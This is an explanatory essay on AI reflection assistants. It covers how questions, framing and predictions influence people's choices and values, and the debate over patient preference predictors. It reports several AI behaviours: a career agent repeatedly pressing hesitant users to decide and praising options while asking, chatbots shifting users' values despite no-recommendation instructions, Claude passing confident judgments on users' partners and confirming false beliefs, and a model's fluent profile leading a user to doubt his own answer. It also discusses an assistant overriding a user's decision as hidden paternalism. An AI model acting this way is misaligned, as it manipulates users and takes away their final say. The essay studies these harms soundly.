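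People made a commitment after just over half of these second requests. They worded those commitments less firmly than any others, at 3.8 on a five-point certainty scale, compared with about 4.3. The agent included praise in 45% of all its requests for a decision, so it could be endorsing an option while asking the person to choose.

People whom the agent pressed more often reported more doubt about their careers at the end (β = 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36). This held after the researchers adjusted for people's age, gender, initial doubt and how much they had written. Of the 32 links the researchers tested between the agent's behaviour and people's final questionnaires, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

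This link is observational, because the trial randomized whether people used the agent or the form, but not how often the agent pressed them. The agent asked again when people hesitated, so indecision could have caused both the extra requests and the later doubt. People who received more praise also ended up more doubtful, but they had been more doubtful to begin with, and that link disappeared once the researchers took this into account.

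Adjusting for doubt at the start doesn't rule out the same problem with pressure. Someone might discover on the second day that the career they want requires a degree they can't afford. They would then hesitate more, receive more requests to decide, and finish with more doubt, even if the requests did no harm. The link between pressure and doubt was also weaker when the researchers left out the planning day, on which the agent pressed people most, and it was not significant among the students. Nothing the agent did predicted how people felt a month later.

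Pressure is still a plausible cause of the doubt, because the form could ask for each decision only once. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same agent and randomly limiting how often it may ask. Pressure would explain only part of the trial's result, since pressing wasn't linked to lower commitment or a weaker sense of purpose.

Nepal and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask for a decision only once, accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, and never praise an option while asking someone to choose. Developers can check transcripts to see whether an agent follows these rules, which they can't do with an instruction to be gently challenging. To challenge users more, Nepal and colleagues suggest adding a second model that only raises one counterpoint per session. An assistant would lose little by following the three rules, even if pressuring people to decide turns out to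 be harmless.

### When feeling answerable helps

People may find it harder to leave a question open when an agent is waiting for the answer than when the question is on a form. This sense of being expected to answer can also help someone who has already decided what to do. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed people to set three goals for the coming month with an AI career coach called Leon, with a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no help. They analysed the 323 who passed the attention checks and returned two weeks later.

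| | Leon | Questionnaire | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks (1–7, self-rated) | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.02 |
| How specific the goals were (0–4) | 2.04 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Leon's users made significantly more progress than people who had no help, but not significantly more than those who filled in the questionnaire. They felt more accountable for their goals than either group and were more willing to recommend the system. Their goals didn't fit their interests and values any better.

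The paper's title overstates the trial's findings. People who felt accountable reported more progress, but they may already have cared more about their goals. The comparison with the questionnaire may also be unfair to Leon. The questionnaire took at least 20 minutes and 53 people abandoned it, so those who finished may have been unusually diligent.

Both trials suggest that much of the benefit comes from answering good questions, and that a form can present them nearly as well as an agent. An agent seems more useful for turning a vague intention into a specific plan. If Ruth has decided to take the job, an agent could help by asking what date she will give notice by, but asking for a date while she is still undecided might push her into a choice.

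### What counts as success?

The career programme aimed to help people commit to a path, so its questionnaires measure commitment as a gain and doubt as a loss. But suppose a participant arrives intending to become an accountant because her father is one. Over the four days she realises that she dislikes the work, and she leaves with more doubt. The reflection has helped her, but her answers will make the programme's results slightly worse.

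Some evidence suggests that the extra doubt in the trial was mostly a less useful kind. The agent hardly ever raised an objection, so it gave people few new reasons to doubt their plans. People who were pressed more often by the agent didn't list more careers that they were still considering. When asked how the study had changed the way they thought about themselves, about two thirds of the agent's users described no change. But a month later, the agent's users were exploring a wider range of careers than the people who had used the form, which may have been good for some of them.

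A questionnaire score can't distinguish these cases, but a person's reasons might. If Ruth becomes less sure because she has noticed that she doesn't know whether the employer allows remote work, she now knows what to find out. If she becomes less sure because an agent has asked her three times to pick, she has learned nothing about the job.

Researchers could avoid the problem by judging the reflection itself. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Before Action*, developed a way to code how many aspects of a decision someone considers and how far they elaborate on each. They applied it to the reflections of 40 people, who tended to think they had reflected more broadly and deeply than the coding showed. So users' own reports are a poor test of whether a conversation made them think.

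The researchers rightly don't want the coding to be used as a grade. Someone may have good reasons for considering only one aspect, and many users said they did when the agent paused to ask them. A person can also cover every aspect at length and still make a decision that suits them badly.

*Reflective Agency* proposes an ethical framework that instead judges AI journaling apps by whether people keep the ability to interpret their own experience. It examines six widely used apps and how people responded to them, and warns that automating too much of the reflection can erode that ability. By this standard, the career agent did well in one respect, because it almost never answered a reflective question on the participant's behalf.

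Later regret seems closest to what Ruth cares about, but none of these studies measured it, and it takes months or years to appear. Even measuring it may not show whether the assistant helped, since Ruth might be glad of whichever choice she makes. Researchers could at least record what people know about their options before and after the conversation, what they do about any remaining doubts, and whether they still endorse their decision a year later.

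## Can questions change what the user wants?

A reflection assistant that never gives advice still chooses what to ask and how to word it. For example, Ruth's assistant could ask, "What do you want to do about the job offer?" Rewording that question could push her answer in some direction.

| What the rewording does | Example |
|---|---|
| Makes one consideration salient | "Knowing how much Tom wants to stay, what do you want to do about the offer?" |
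| Presupposes something | "What would help you feel ready for the move?" |
| Limits the options | "Do you want to accept or decline?" |
| Sets the order | "What do you enjoy most about living with Tom? And what do you want to do about the offer?" |
| Invites a public commitment | "What do you want to do about the offer? I can tell Tom tonight." |

Mentioning Tom's wishes brings them to mind just as Ruth answers, even though she already knew them. The question about feeling ready implies that she is going to move and is only nervous about it, and objecting to that assumption takes more effort than answering the question. "Accept or decline?" leaves out negotiating, and she may not notice the omission. Bringing up Tom first can affect how she sees the offer, just as the order of her own thoughts can. Once Tom has heard her answer, she has to explain herself to him if she changes her mind.

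Even a single word in a question can affect the answer. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then discussed it. One struggled to say whether she wanted her country to be "secure and stable" because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. Several said that changing one word would have changed their answer.

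The plain question won't help Ruth if she is undecided. To help her, the assistant has to mention something, and she will give more attention to what it mentions than to what it leaves out. Even asking her to name a salary instead of making a choice could change the result, as it did for the gamblers in Las Vegas. Since the assistant can't avoid all influence, we need to know how strong the influence is and which kinds are acceptable.

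### The question-behaviour effect

Psychologists have long studied whether asking people about an action makes them more likely to do it. They call this the question-behaviour effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which students answered questions about their intention to exercise. Two months later, 26% of them reported exercising, compared with 14% of other students.

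Most results are much less dramatic. Wood and colleagues combined 116 tests of the effect, on behaviour ranging from flossing to giving blood, and found an average of 0.24 standard deviations. If 50 in 100 people get a flu jab without being asked about it, an effect of that size means that about 60 do when asked. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) found a smaller average, and smaller effects in the better-controlled studies. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) included only randomised trials about health, and its average would raise the number getting the jab from 50 to 52 or 53.

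| Meta-analysis | What it combined | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116 tests, not all randomised | 0.24 |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 116 tests plus 18 estimated missing ones | 0.15 |
| Wilding and colleagues | Tests on many kinds of behaviour | 0.14 |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomised health trials | 0.06 |
| The same, preregistered trials only | 6 trials | −0.02 |

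Publication bias arises when researchers publish the studies that find an effect but not the others. In a commentary on the Wood review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) explain that this is a particular risk here because researchers often test the effect as a small side experiment within a larger study and don't report it if nothing happens. Preregistration guards against this because researchers publish their plan before they see the results. In the six preregistered trials, which included about 59,000 people, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. In the largest, nearly 20,000 people received a questionnaire about bowel cancer screening along with the usual letter, and the questionnaire made no difference to how many took the test.

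Miles and colleagues still conclude that the effect is real, though small and inconsistent, partly because it was 0.07 in the trials with the least risk of bias. The six preregistered trials studied different behaviours and disagreed with one another, so they don't prove that questions never have an effect. But the evidence is too weak to show that an ordinary question reliably changes what people do. Rodrigues and colleagues add that researchers need to compare questionnaires with simple reminders, since the benefit may come from just mentioning the subject.

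Researchers also disagree about how the effect works. Levav and Fitzsimons (2006), in *When Questions Change Behavior*, found that questions had more influence when people could easily imagine the action. But across the studies in the Wood review, questions had slightly less influence on actions that were easier to imagine. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*, report that one team tested whether people act to stay consistent with their answer and found no support for this.

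Ruth's assistant asked her earlier which decision she would find harder to live with. In the Wood review, studies that asked about regret had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.26 for the others. That is mildly reassuring, but those studies mostly asked about things people already approved of, such as giving blood, whereas Ruth is choosing between two respectable options. Questions may strengthen existing attitudes more than they create new ones. In an experiment that Spangenberg and colleagues describe, a general question about buying candy bars made people more likely to choose the ones they liked and less likely to choose the ones they disliked.

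In another of their examples, which is closer to her case, asking people whether they would buy one new brand of ice cream influenced what they did, but asking about two new brands did not. "Do you want to take the job?" might therefore favour the job slightly, compared with a question that also mentions staying. An experiment on ice cream is weak evidence for this, but naming both options takes only a few words.

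### Three chatbots that gave no recommendation

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested conversations much more like Ruth's. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, they had 200 American adults advise strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live. In another, an 18-year-old's stepfather wants him to study law instead of becoming a personal trainer. In the third, a 23-year-old plans to move away from a family that depends on his rent and his care for a younger sibling.

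Each participant went through three phases, with the dilemmas in varying order:

1. They read a dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a values questionnaire, all without AI.
2. They read another dilemma. A group of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, 50 with Claude and 50 with Gemini, for at least five messages or until ten minutes had passed. The other 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words, in which the same three models had restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Everyone then wrote advice and answered another part of the questionnaire.
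3. They did the same for the last dilemma, without AI.

The chatbots had instructions to act as thinking partners and never to recommend an action, argue for any value or settle the matter. The instructions didn't name any values. Every conversation opened with the same message, which asked for the main considerations.

The questionnaire describes people with various values, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to each person. Rahman and colleagues grouped most of the values into personal values, such as achievement, power, independence and excitement, and social values, such as security, tradition and care for others. They subtracted each participant's average rating from that participant's scores, because somebody who rates everything 5 isn't prioritizing any of the values. They then subtracted the social score from the personal one, so a result above zero means the participant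 gives more weight to personal values.

All four groups began slightly on the social side, between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups moved to the personal side.

| | Shift towards personal values, compared with the fixed text | In standard deviations (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

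By the end of the third phase, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for values such as achievement and power. People rated caring about others almost as highly as before, so they seem to have become more sympathetic to ambition without becoming more selfish.

Participants' ratings of the AI on qualities such as intelligence, likeability and trustworthiness did not predict whose priorities shifted, so a developer who relied on user satisfaction would have missed the effect. The conversations did affect the advice, which shared more words and ideas with the person's own chat than with someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma.

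Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models may pass on the values of the Western, educated populations they tend to reflect. The experiment doesn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that thinking harder about these dilemmas leads people to take ambition more seriously, even without any bias in the chatbots. People who chatted spent almost four minutes longer on the second phase than those who read the text, and they had to put their own thoughts into words. A control group that spent the same time writing down its own thoughts would help to separate the two explanations.

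### Would it change a real decision?

Nobody in the experiment made a decision about their own life. Rahman and colleagues also didn't score which option the advice favoured, so we don't know whether the conversations led more people to recommend taking the job. Someone can rate achievement higher on a questionnaire and still advise a stranger against taking the job.

A small shift would matter most to people who are nearly undecided. In the earlier calculation, Ruth should move if she gives her career more than half the weight. A slight push could change her decision if she gives it 0.48, but not if she gives it 0.3. People close to the threshold are probably also the most likely to ask an assistant for help. Rahman and colleagues point out that people may be more open to influence when a dilemma is their own. They could also be less open to it, since Ruth knows far more about her life with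 Tom than a stranger could learn from a few hundred words.

The shift faded quickly, but if Ruth accepts the job right after the conversation, she may still be bound by that decision once her priorities return to normal. She could wait before answering, though the experiment doesn't show how long. Participants had moved on to a different dilemma by the third phase, so the effect may have faded because the subject changed, not because time passed. It might return when Ruth reopens the conversation about the job.

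Other kinds of influence last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which five-minute chats with bots designed to change people's moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect.

### Seeing an AI's picture of oneself

Seeing a prediction can also change a person's mind. The 20 participants in *AI and My Values* chatted with an AI companion called Day for about a month. A language model then used those chats to predict each person's answers to all 57 items of the values questionnaire, with a reason for each prediction. About 64% of the predictions were within one point of the person's own answer on the six-point scale. When participants compared charts of their own answers and the predicted ones without knowing which was which, 5 of the 20 preferred the predicted ones.

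One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable society 5 out of 6. The model gave him 2 because he had never mentioned the subject, wrongly treating his silence as indifference. Its fluent explanation led him to doubt his own answer, and he agreed with it, saying that he just didn't think about the subject. Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, add that some participants revised their view of themselves on the spot, and that several noticed themselves doing so.

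Other participants pushed back. One laughed when the model inferred, partly from his mention of a cheap kebab, that he didn't care about wealth. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since one woman realised from the model's reasoning that she had misread several questions. The study had no comparison group, and we can't tell from the interviews whether the changes lasted.

Ruth has to come up with her own answer to a question, even a leading one, whereas a prediction gives her both an answer and reasons to believe it. Suppose her assistant tells her that she puts Tom first, and cites the transfer she turned down. This is plausible enough that she may start to see herself that way, although the assistant doesn't know about the many times she put her work first, which she had no reason to mention. Yun and colleagues also warn that a profile can turn a passing mood into a fixed trait.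 If the assistant has mostly heard from Ruth during ten difficult days, it may describe her in a way she won't recognise in the spring.

### Clarifying values or judging for the user

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure how often AI conversations could lead people away from their own values. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during one week in December 2025, in a way that kept the conversations private. One of their scales separates helping people clarify their values from making value judgments for them:

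- **None:** the AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment.
- **Mild:** the user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say.
- **Moderate:** the user regularly relies on the AI to decide what is right or wrong.
- **Severe:** the user systematically hands moral judgment over to the AI.

On this scale, asking Ruth what she would miss about living with Tom is clarification, while telling her that Tom is selfish and that she deserves better is judgment. The second response is typical of what the researchers found. In the worst cases, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude confidently judged their partners' characters.

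Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers had similar scales for distorted beliefs and for handing actions over to the AI, such as having it script personal messages. Ruth's question about Tom and the job falls under relationships and lifestyle, where moderate and severe cases across the three scales made up about 8% of conversations. For software development, the rate was below 1%.

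These are rates of potential harm. The researchers looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. They warn that distorted value judgments may still have occurred, because they could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. In separate data from users who rated their chats, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average.

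The scale detects verdicts, so it would miss the effect that Rahman and colleagues found. They instructed their chatbots to help people reason and to leave the recommendation to them, which is almost exactly what Sharma and colleagues classify as "none". An assistant could do the same with Ruth and still change how much weight she gives to her career.

### When is influence objectionable?

Ruth would accept some kinds of influence. If a question reminds her to find out about remote working, what she learns may change what she wants, and she will be grateful. We could judge other cases by whether she could notice the influence, whether she would endorse it once she knew about it, and whether it serves the interests of whoever is asking.

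If Ruth notices an influence, she can try to discount it. She can see that a question favours Tom when it begins by mentioning his wishes, but she can't see an option that the question leaves out. Noticing doesn't always protect people, though. Some interviewees felt the AI's reasoning sway them and changed their minds anyway. Influence can also be objectionable even when it's obvious, like the career agent's repeated requests for a decision. And unnoticed influence can be harmless, as when a patient tone helps Ruth think.

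Endorsement is a better test, but the influence can produce the endorsement. Sharma and colleagues found users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most still held those beliefs. If a leading question persuades Ruth to take the job, she may well approve of the question afterwards. A fairer test is whether she would have agreed to this way of questioning before she knew which answer it would lead to. She would probably accept spending equal time on Tom and on the job, but probably not a question that assumed she was moving, even if she was later glad she moved. This test works even when she has no settled wish about the job, because she can still have a view about how she wants to be questioned.

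The asker's interests matter for a different reason. If the assistant's maker earns a commission from a removals firm, and the assistant asks Ruth when she would like to look at moving dates, she has good reason to suspect that the question may be meant to make money and not to help her. But influence can be objectionable even when nobody gains from it. The three AI companies had no obvious interest in making people value achievement more, yet somebody who took a job under that influence could reasonably complain. A question also isn't wrong just because the asker gains from it, since a shop assistant who asks for your size also hopes to sell you a jacket.

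So the main test should be whether the user would have agreed to the method in advance. Noticing the method matters because it lets users apply the test themselves. Users can't see what a company has trained its assistant to do, so a conflict of interest is a reason for outsiders to check more carefully. Whether the shift in the experiment passes the test depends on its cause. Most people would accept a conversation that changed their priorities by making them think longer, but fewer would accept one that favoured ambition whatever the topic.

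### How well do the safeguards work?

The most obvious safeguard is to tell an assistant not to recommend anything. The chatbots in *Deflecting the Value Compass* had that instruction, and it didn't prevent the shift. It may have made the shift smaller, but the experiment didn't test this, because it had no comparison group whose chatbot was free to recommend. Warnings may not help much either. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which people wrote with an AI that favoured one side of a debate. Their opinions moved towards that side, most of them didn't realise it, and warning them made no difference.

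An assistant could also ask an open question before it offers a list. Yun and colleagues suggest prompts such as "tell me what you think first", but they haven't tested whether this reduces influence. The idea makes sense because Ruth would have a record of her own view to compare with what she says later. But, as with the investment assistant ExtendAI, writing out her case may commit her to it. The assistant could reduce this risk by asking what is on her mind instead of what she has decided.

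Rahman and colleagues varied the order of their dilemmas, a standard practice in experiments that works because the effects of different orders cancel out across many people. This doesn't help Ruth if she goes through the topics only once, so the assistant would have to let her consider Tom first on one occasion and the job first on another. If she reaches different conclusions, she has learned that she is still undecided.

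Showing Ruth the assistant's guess reveals one source of influence and lets her correct it. But the interviews suggest that the guess can also persuade her, especially if it comes with fluent reasons. Yun and colleagues recommend also showing reasons against the guess, how uncertain it is, and which messages it is based on, but they haven't tested these additions either. If the assistant shows its guess only after Ruth has answered for herself, the guess can't influence her first answer, and she can compare the two.

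## If a prediction were accurate, would there still be a reason to ask?

Questions take effort to answer and can influence what Ruth wants, so if her assistant could predict her wishes accurately, it might seem better to stop asking. Medical ethicists have argued about this for almost twenty years, because some patients can't answer questions.

### When the patient can't answer

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that roughly a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when doctors need a decision. Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, most often a relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen.

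Surrogates often guess wrong about what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies in which patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imaginary situations, and their surrogates separately guessed their answers. The guesses were right about 68% of the time, and were no better when the patient had picked the surrogate or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that surrogates in the same review were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time about treatment in dementia.

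Even highly accurate predictions may reflect little knowledge of the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a drug that dissolves clots after a stroke, and the surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right slightly more often.

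### Predicting from other patients

Shalowitz and colleagues drew a simple rule from opinion surveys and compared its predictions with those of surrogates. Under the rule, everyone wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and nobody wants it otherwise. On the same scenarios, which were probably easier than most, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%.

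In 2014 the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the Patient Preference Predictor. A preference predictor is a statistical or AI model that estimates what a patient who cannot decide would have chosen. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want. The model would then find respondents who resemble the patient and might show, for example, that 90% of them would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had severe dementia. Rid and Wendler suggested that families could use the prediction as a starting point for discussion, or that doctors could follow it unless the family objected. In a stronger version, doctors could set the prediction aside only if they had compelling reasons to think it contradicted the patient's values.

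*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% said they would want doctors to use a preference predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first predictor built with machine learning. The study used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. All three of its models did better than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate. As with the stroke drug, we would need to know how many participants wanted resuscitation to judge how impressive that figure is. Hospitals have not yet adopted any predictor, according to *Patient preference predictors revisited*.

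Critics objected that a model of this kind leaves out the patient's own values and reasons, even when it gives the right answer. In 2024 Brian Earp and others, including Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. They would train a language model on the patient's medical records and writing, such as emails and blog posts. Doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want.

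### The dispute over the P4 in 2026

In a March 2026 paper, Funer and Hempeler accept that a P4 could help when nobody knows what the patient wanted, but they rank its predictions below wishes the patient expressed beforehand. An advance directive, a document in which people set out their wishes for future treatment, is direct evidence of what the patient decided, whereas a prediction is an inference about what the patient would probably prefer. Funer and Hempeler therefore want developers to put as much effort into helping people discuss and record their wishes as into predicting them.

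Advance directives have problems of their own. Few people write one, and the directives they write are often vague. Wishes also change. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research in which only 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable over time.

In April, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, replied to the critics who had published by then. Some had pointed out that nobody can check a P4's answer against the wishes of a patient in a coma. Earp and colleagues answer that the same is true of a relative's guess, and they propose testing predictors and relatives on the same people while those people can still say what they want. They concede that trivial changes in wording can alter a language model's answers, but note that framing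 affects people too. They have not yet finished and tested a P4, and they think only experiments can show whether it would work well enough.

They also welcome other ethicists' suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive for someone to edit and approve while they are well. This would turn a prediction into an expressed wish, so it could satisfy both sides. But people may approve a draft without making the decision it contains, which is the risk Ruth faced with the finished refusal in her drafts folder.

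In May, Marchegiani (2026) raised a new objection in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. The April paper came out too early to answer it.

1. A P4 should give the answer the patient would have given, and should reach it from the patient's own values instead of from what similar people want.
2. The patient's records either contain evidence of those values that bears on the decision, or they don't.
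3. If they do, doctors and relatives would do better to read the evidence themselves. Training a model on a message discards who the patient was writing to, when, and whether it was a joke. So the P4 is unnecessary.
4. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training data. So the P4 is unhelpful, and it may also mislead people, because it sounds like the patient.

Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find relevant statements in the patient's records, show them word for word with their dates and context, and sort them into those for and against the treatment. Relatives and doctors would then decide what the statements mean.

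A retriever would suit Ruth's assistant too. It could show her the message in which she told a friend she was glad she had turned down the transfer, and let her judge whether she still feels that way. She would still depend on the assistant to pick the right messages, and a one-sided selection could influence her as much as a leading question.

Step 2 is the weak point of the dilemma. Evidence can be spread over many remarks, none about treatment, and a model might combine them better than a worried relative. Whether models can do this for individuals is an empirical question that researchers have tested outside medicine.

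### How well can models predict one person's answers?

A digital twin is a language model that imitates a particular person, using information about them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked for about two hours with each participant, who also filled in surveys. A model then predicted each participant's answers to 150 questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again. The table gives the results from a revised version of the study, which mainly used Claude Opus 5.5.

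| Source of the prediction | Matches with the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Another model, also trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

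People changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, so we shouldn't expect a model to score 100%. The best model came within about four points of people's own consistency. Earp and colleagues and Marchegiani both cite an accuracy of around 85% from an earlier version of this study. That figure was the model's accuracy divided by people's consistency, not the share of answers it got right.

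The results count against Marchegiani's second step. The interviews contained the answer to only about one question in ten, but gave the model some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. If someone mentioned being a full-time student, for instance, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work. Such inferences start from personal evidence, but no single statement contains the answer. Marchegiani could reply that this example concerns a fact about the person's life rather than a value, and that relatives could draw the same inference from the retrieved statements. The study also did not test the P4 design, which would train a model on one person's records.

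The interviews and surveys helped the model predict people's opinions more than their choices. When participants played economic games for real money, the model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. When people repeated the games, their own choices differed by 0.21. People's accounts of themselves may not show how they behave when money is at stake.

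A second group of twins did much worse at telling people apart. They were built from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. On questions held back from the twins, people repeated their own answers with 81.7% accuracy, and the twins reached 71.7%. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then brought many of the same people back for the 19 new studies in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They scored each prediction by its distance from the person's answer. If someone answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833 because it was off by one step out of six.

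| Source of the prediction | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model given demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Twin given all the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins were about 75% accurate, but a model given no information about the person scored almost as well. The correlation, a weak 0.20, is more revealing because it measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

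Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* how twins can look accurate without capturing anyone in particular. If researchers shuffled the twins' answers among the participants, the group averages would stay the same, but the researchers could learn nothing about individuals from the answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, on which most models stayed close to their general estimates of how people score.

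The two groups of twins probably differ partly because they were asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion and family, which people had often discussed in their interviews, whereas Peng and colleagues chose subjects that were new to the twins. Ruth's assistant might therefore predict her opinion on a familiar subject nearly as reliably as she would repeat it. It has less information about how she would respond to an offer that would move her to another city. Neither study measured considered wishes. A twin that matched Ruth's answers as often as she repeats them would be about as good a guide as her own answer from two weeks ago.

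### If the prediction were perfect

Suppose a future assistant always correctly predicts what Ruth would answer. Its questions would then have no value of information, so according to the calculation from decision theory, it should never ask her anything. Any remaining reason to ask must come from something other than what the assistant would learn.

Funer and Hempeler find a reason to ask in the work of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A performative act, such as signing a contract, changes a situation instead of only providing evidence about it. In their view, an informed choice by someone capable of making it is an act of will, not just a sign of what that person prefers. Buchanan and Brock were writing about patients, but we can apply the argument to Ruth's assistant.

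1. Evidence about Ruth can show the assistant what she would choose.
2. When she deliberately chooses, she also settles the question and authorises others to act on her answer.
3. A prediction is only evidence, however accurate it is.
4. So even a perfect prediction doesn't settle the question for her or authorise anyone to act.
5. Some decisions are Ruth's to settle, and nobody may act on them without her authorisation.
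6. For those decisions, the assistant has a reason to ask even if it knows what she will say.

Elections are a good test of steps 2 to 4. If officials predicted every vote perfectly instead of holding an election, they would know who would have won, but the winner would have no mandate because nobody had voted. Similarly, a surgeon who is certain that a conscious patient would consent to an operation still has to ask. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* applies this to AI and holds that inferred preferences must not replace a patient's own account when the patient can take part.

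The argument is less convincing as a reason to ask every time. Ruth could tell her assistant in January to buy whatever groceries she would have picked. That instruction is itself an act of will, and it authorises the later purchases. So the argument supports getting Ruth's permission to act on predictions, which she can give in advance for a whole class of decisions. Patients could do the same by naming a predictor in their advance directive.

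It also gives doctors no reason to reject a P4 for a patient who is in a coma and left no instructions, because that patient can't perform an act of will. But it does explain why doctors might follow an advance directive even when a prediction is slightly more likely to match what the patient would say.

### Having the final say

The philosopher David Enoch separates two things people may value in autonomy: non-alienation, which means living a life that fits your own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the final say. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), he argues that what a person would have agreed to can matter when non-alienation is at stake, but can't replace actual consent when sovereignty is at stake.

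A perfect predictor could arrange Ruth's life to fit her values in every detail and still leave her without a say in it. A patient in a coma can no longer exercise sovereignty, so a life or death that fits their commitments may be all that others can still provide. This makes the coma the strongest case for using a predictor, but a poor guide to how an assistant should treat someone who can answer.

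In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), Daniel Groll asks how people who act for someone should take that person's will into account. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to accept a job offer. In Groll's terms, the assistant treats her will as substantively decisive if it sends the acceptance because it judges that her wish outweighs everything else it knows about her welfare. It treats her will as structurally decisive if it sends the acceptance because she has decided and the matter is hers, without weighing her wish against her welfare.

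The employer receives the same letter in both cases, but the first assistant would have held it back if other considerations had outweighed the user's wishes. Groll thinks we owe a competent person the second assistant's kind of treatment, and that following someone's wishes can fail to respect that person if the wishes merely happened to outweigh the other considerations.

This matters most when the assistant can perfectly predict Ruth's considered wish, not just her next answer. Suppose it correctly predicts that she would decline after two weeks of reflection, but this evening she tells it to accept. On Groll's view, it can warn her and suggest she ask for more time, but if she still says "accept", it should send the acceptance. Refusing would give her future self an authority over her that she never granted, which is the hidden paternalism that critics of prediction fear.

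### Koralus on asking instead of steering

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) offers a different reason, which is the effect on people of having a system make their choices. People need help because modern life presents more decisions than anyone can handle alone. But if AI systems steer them by framing their options, people end up with what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".

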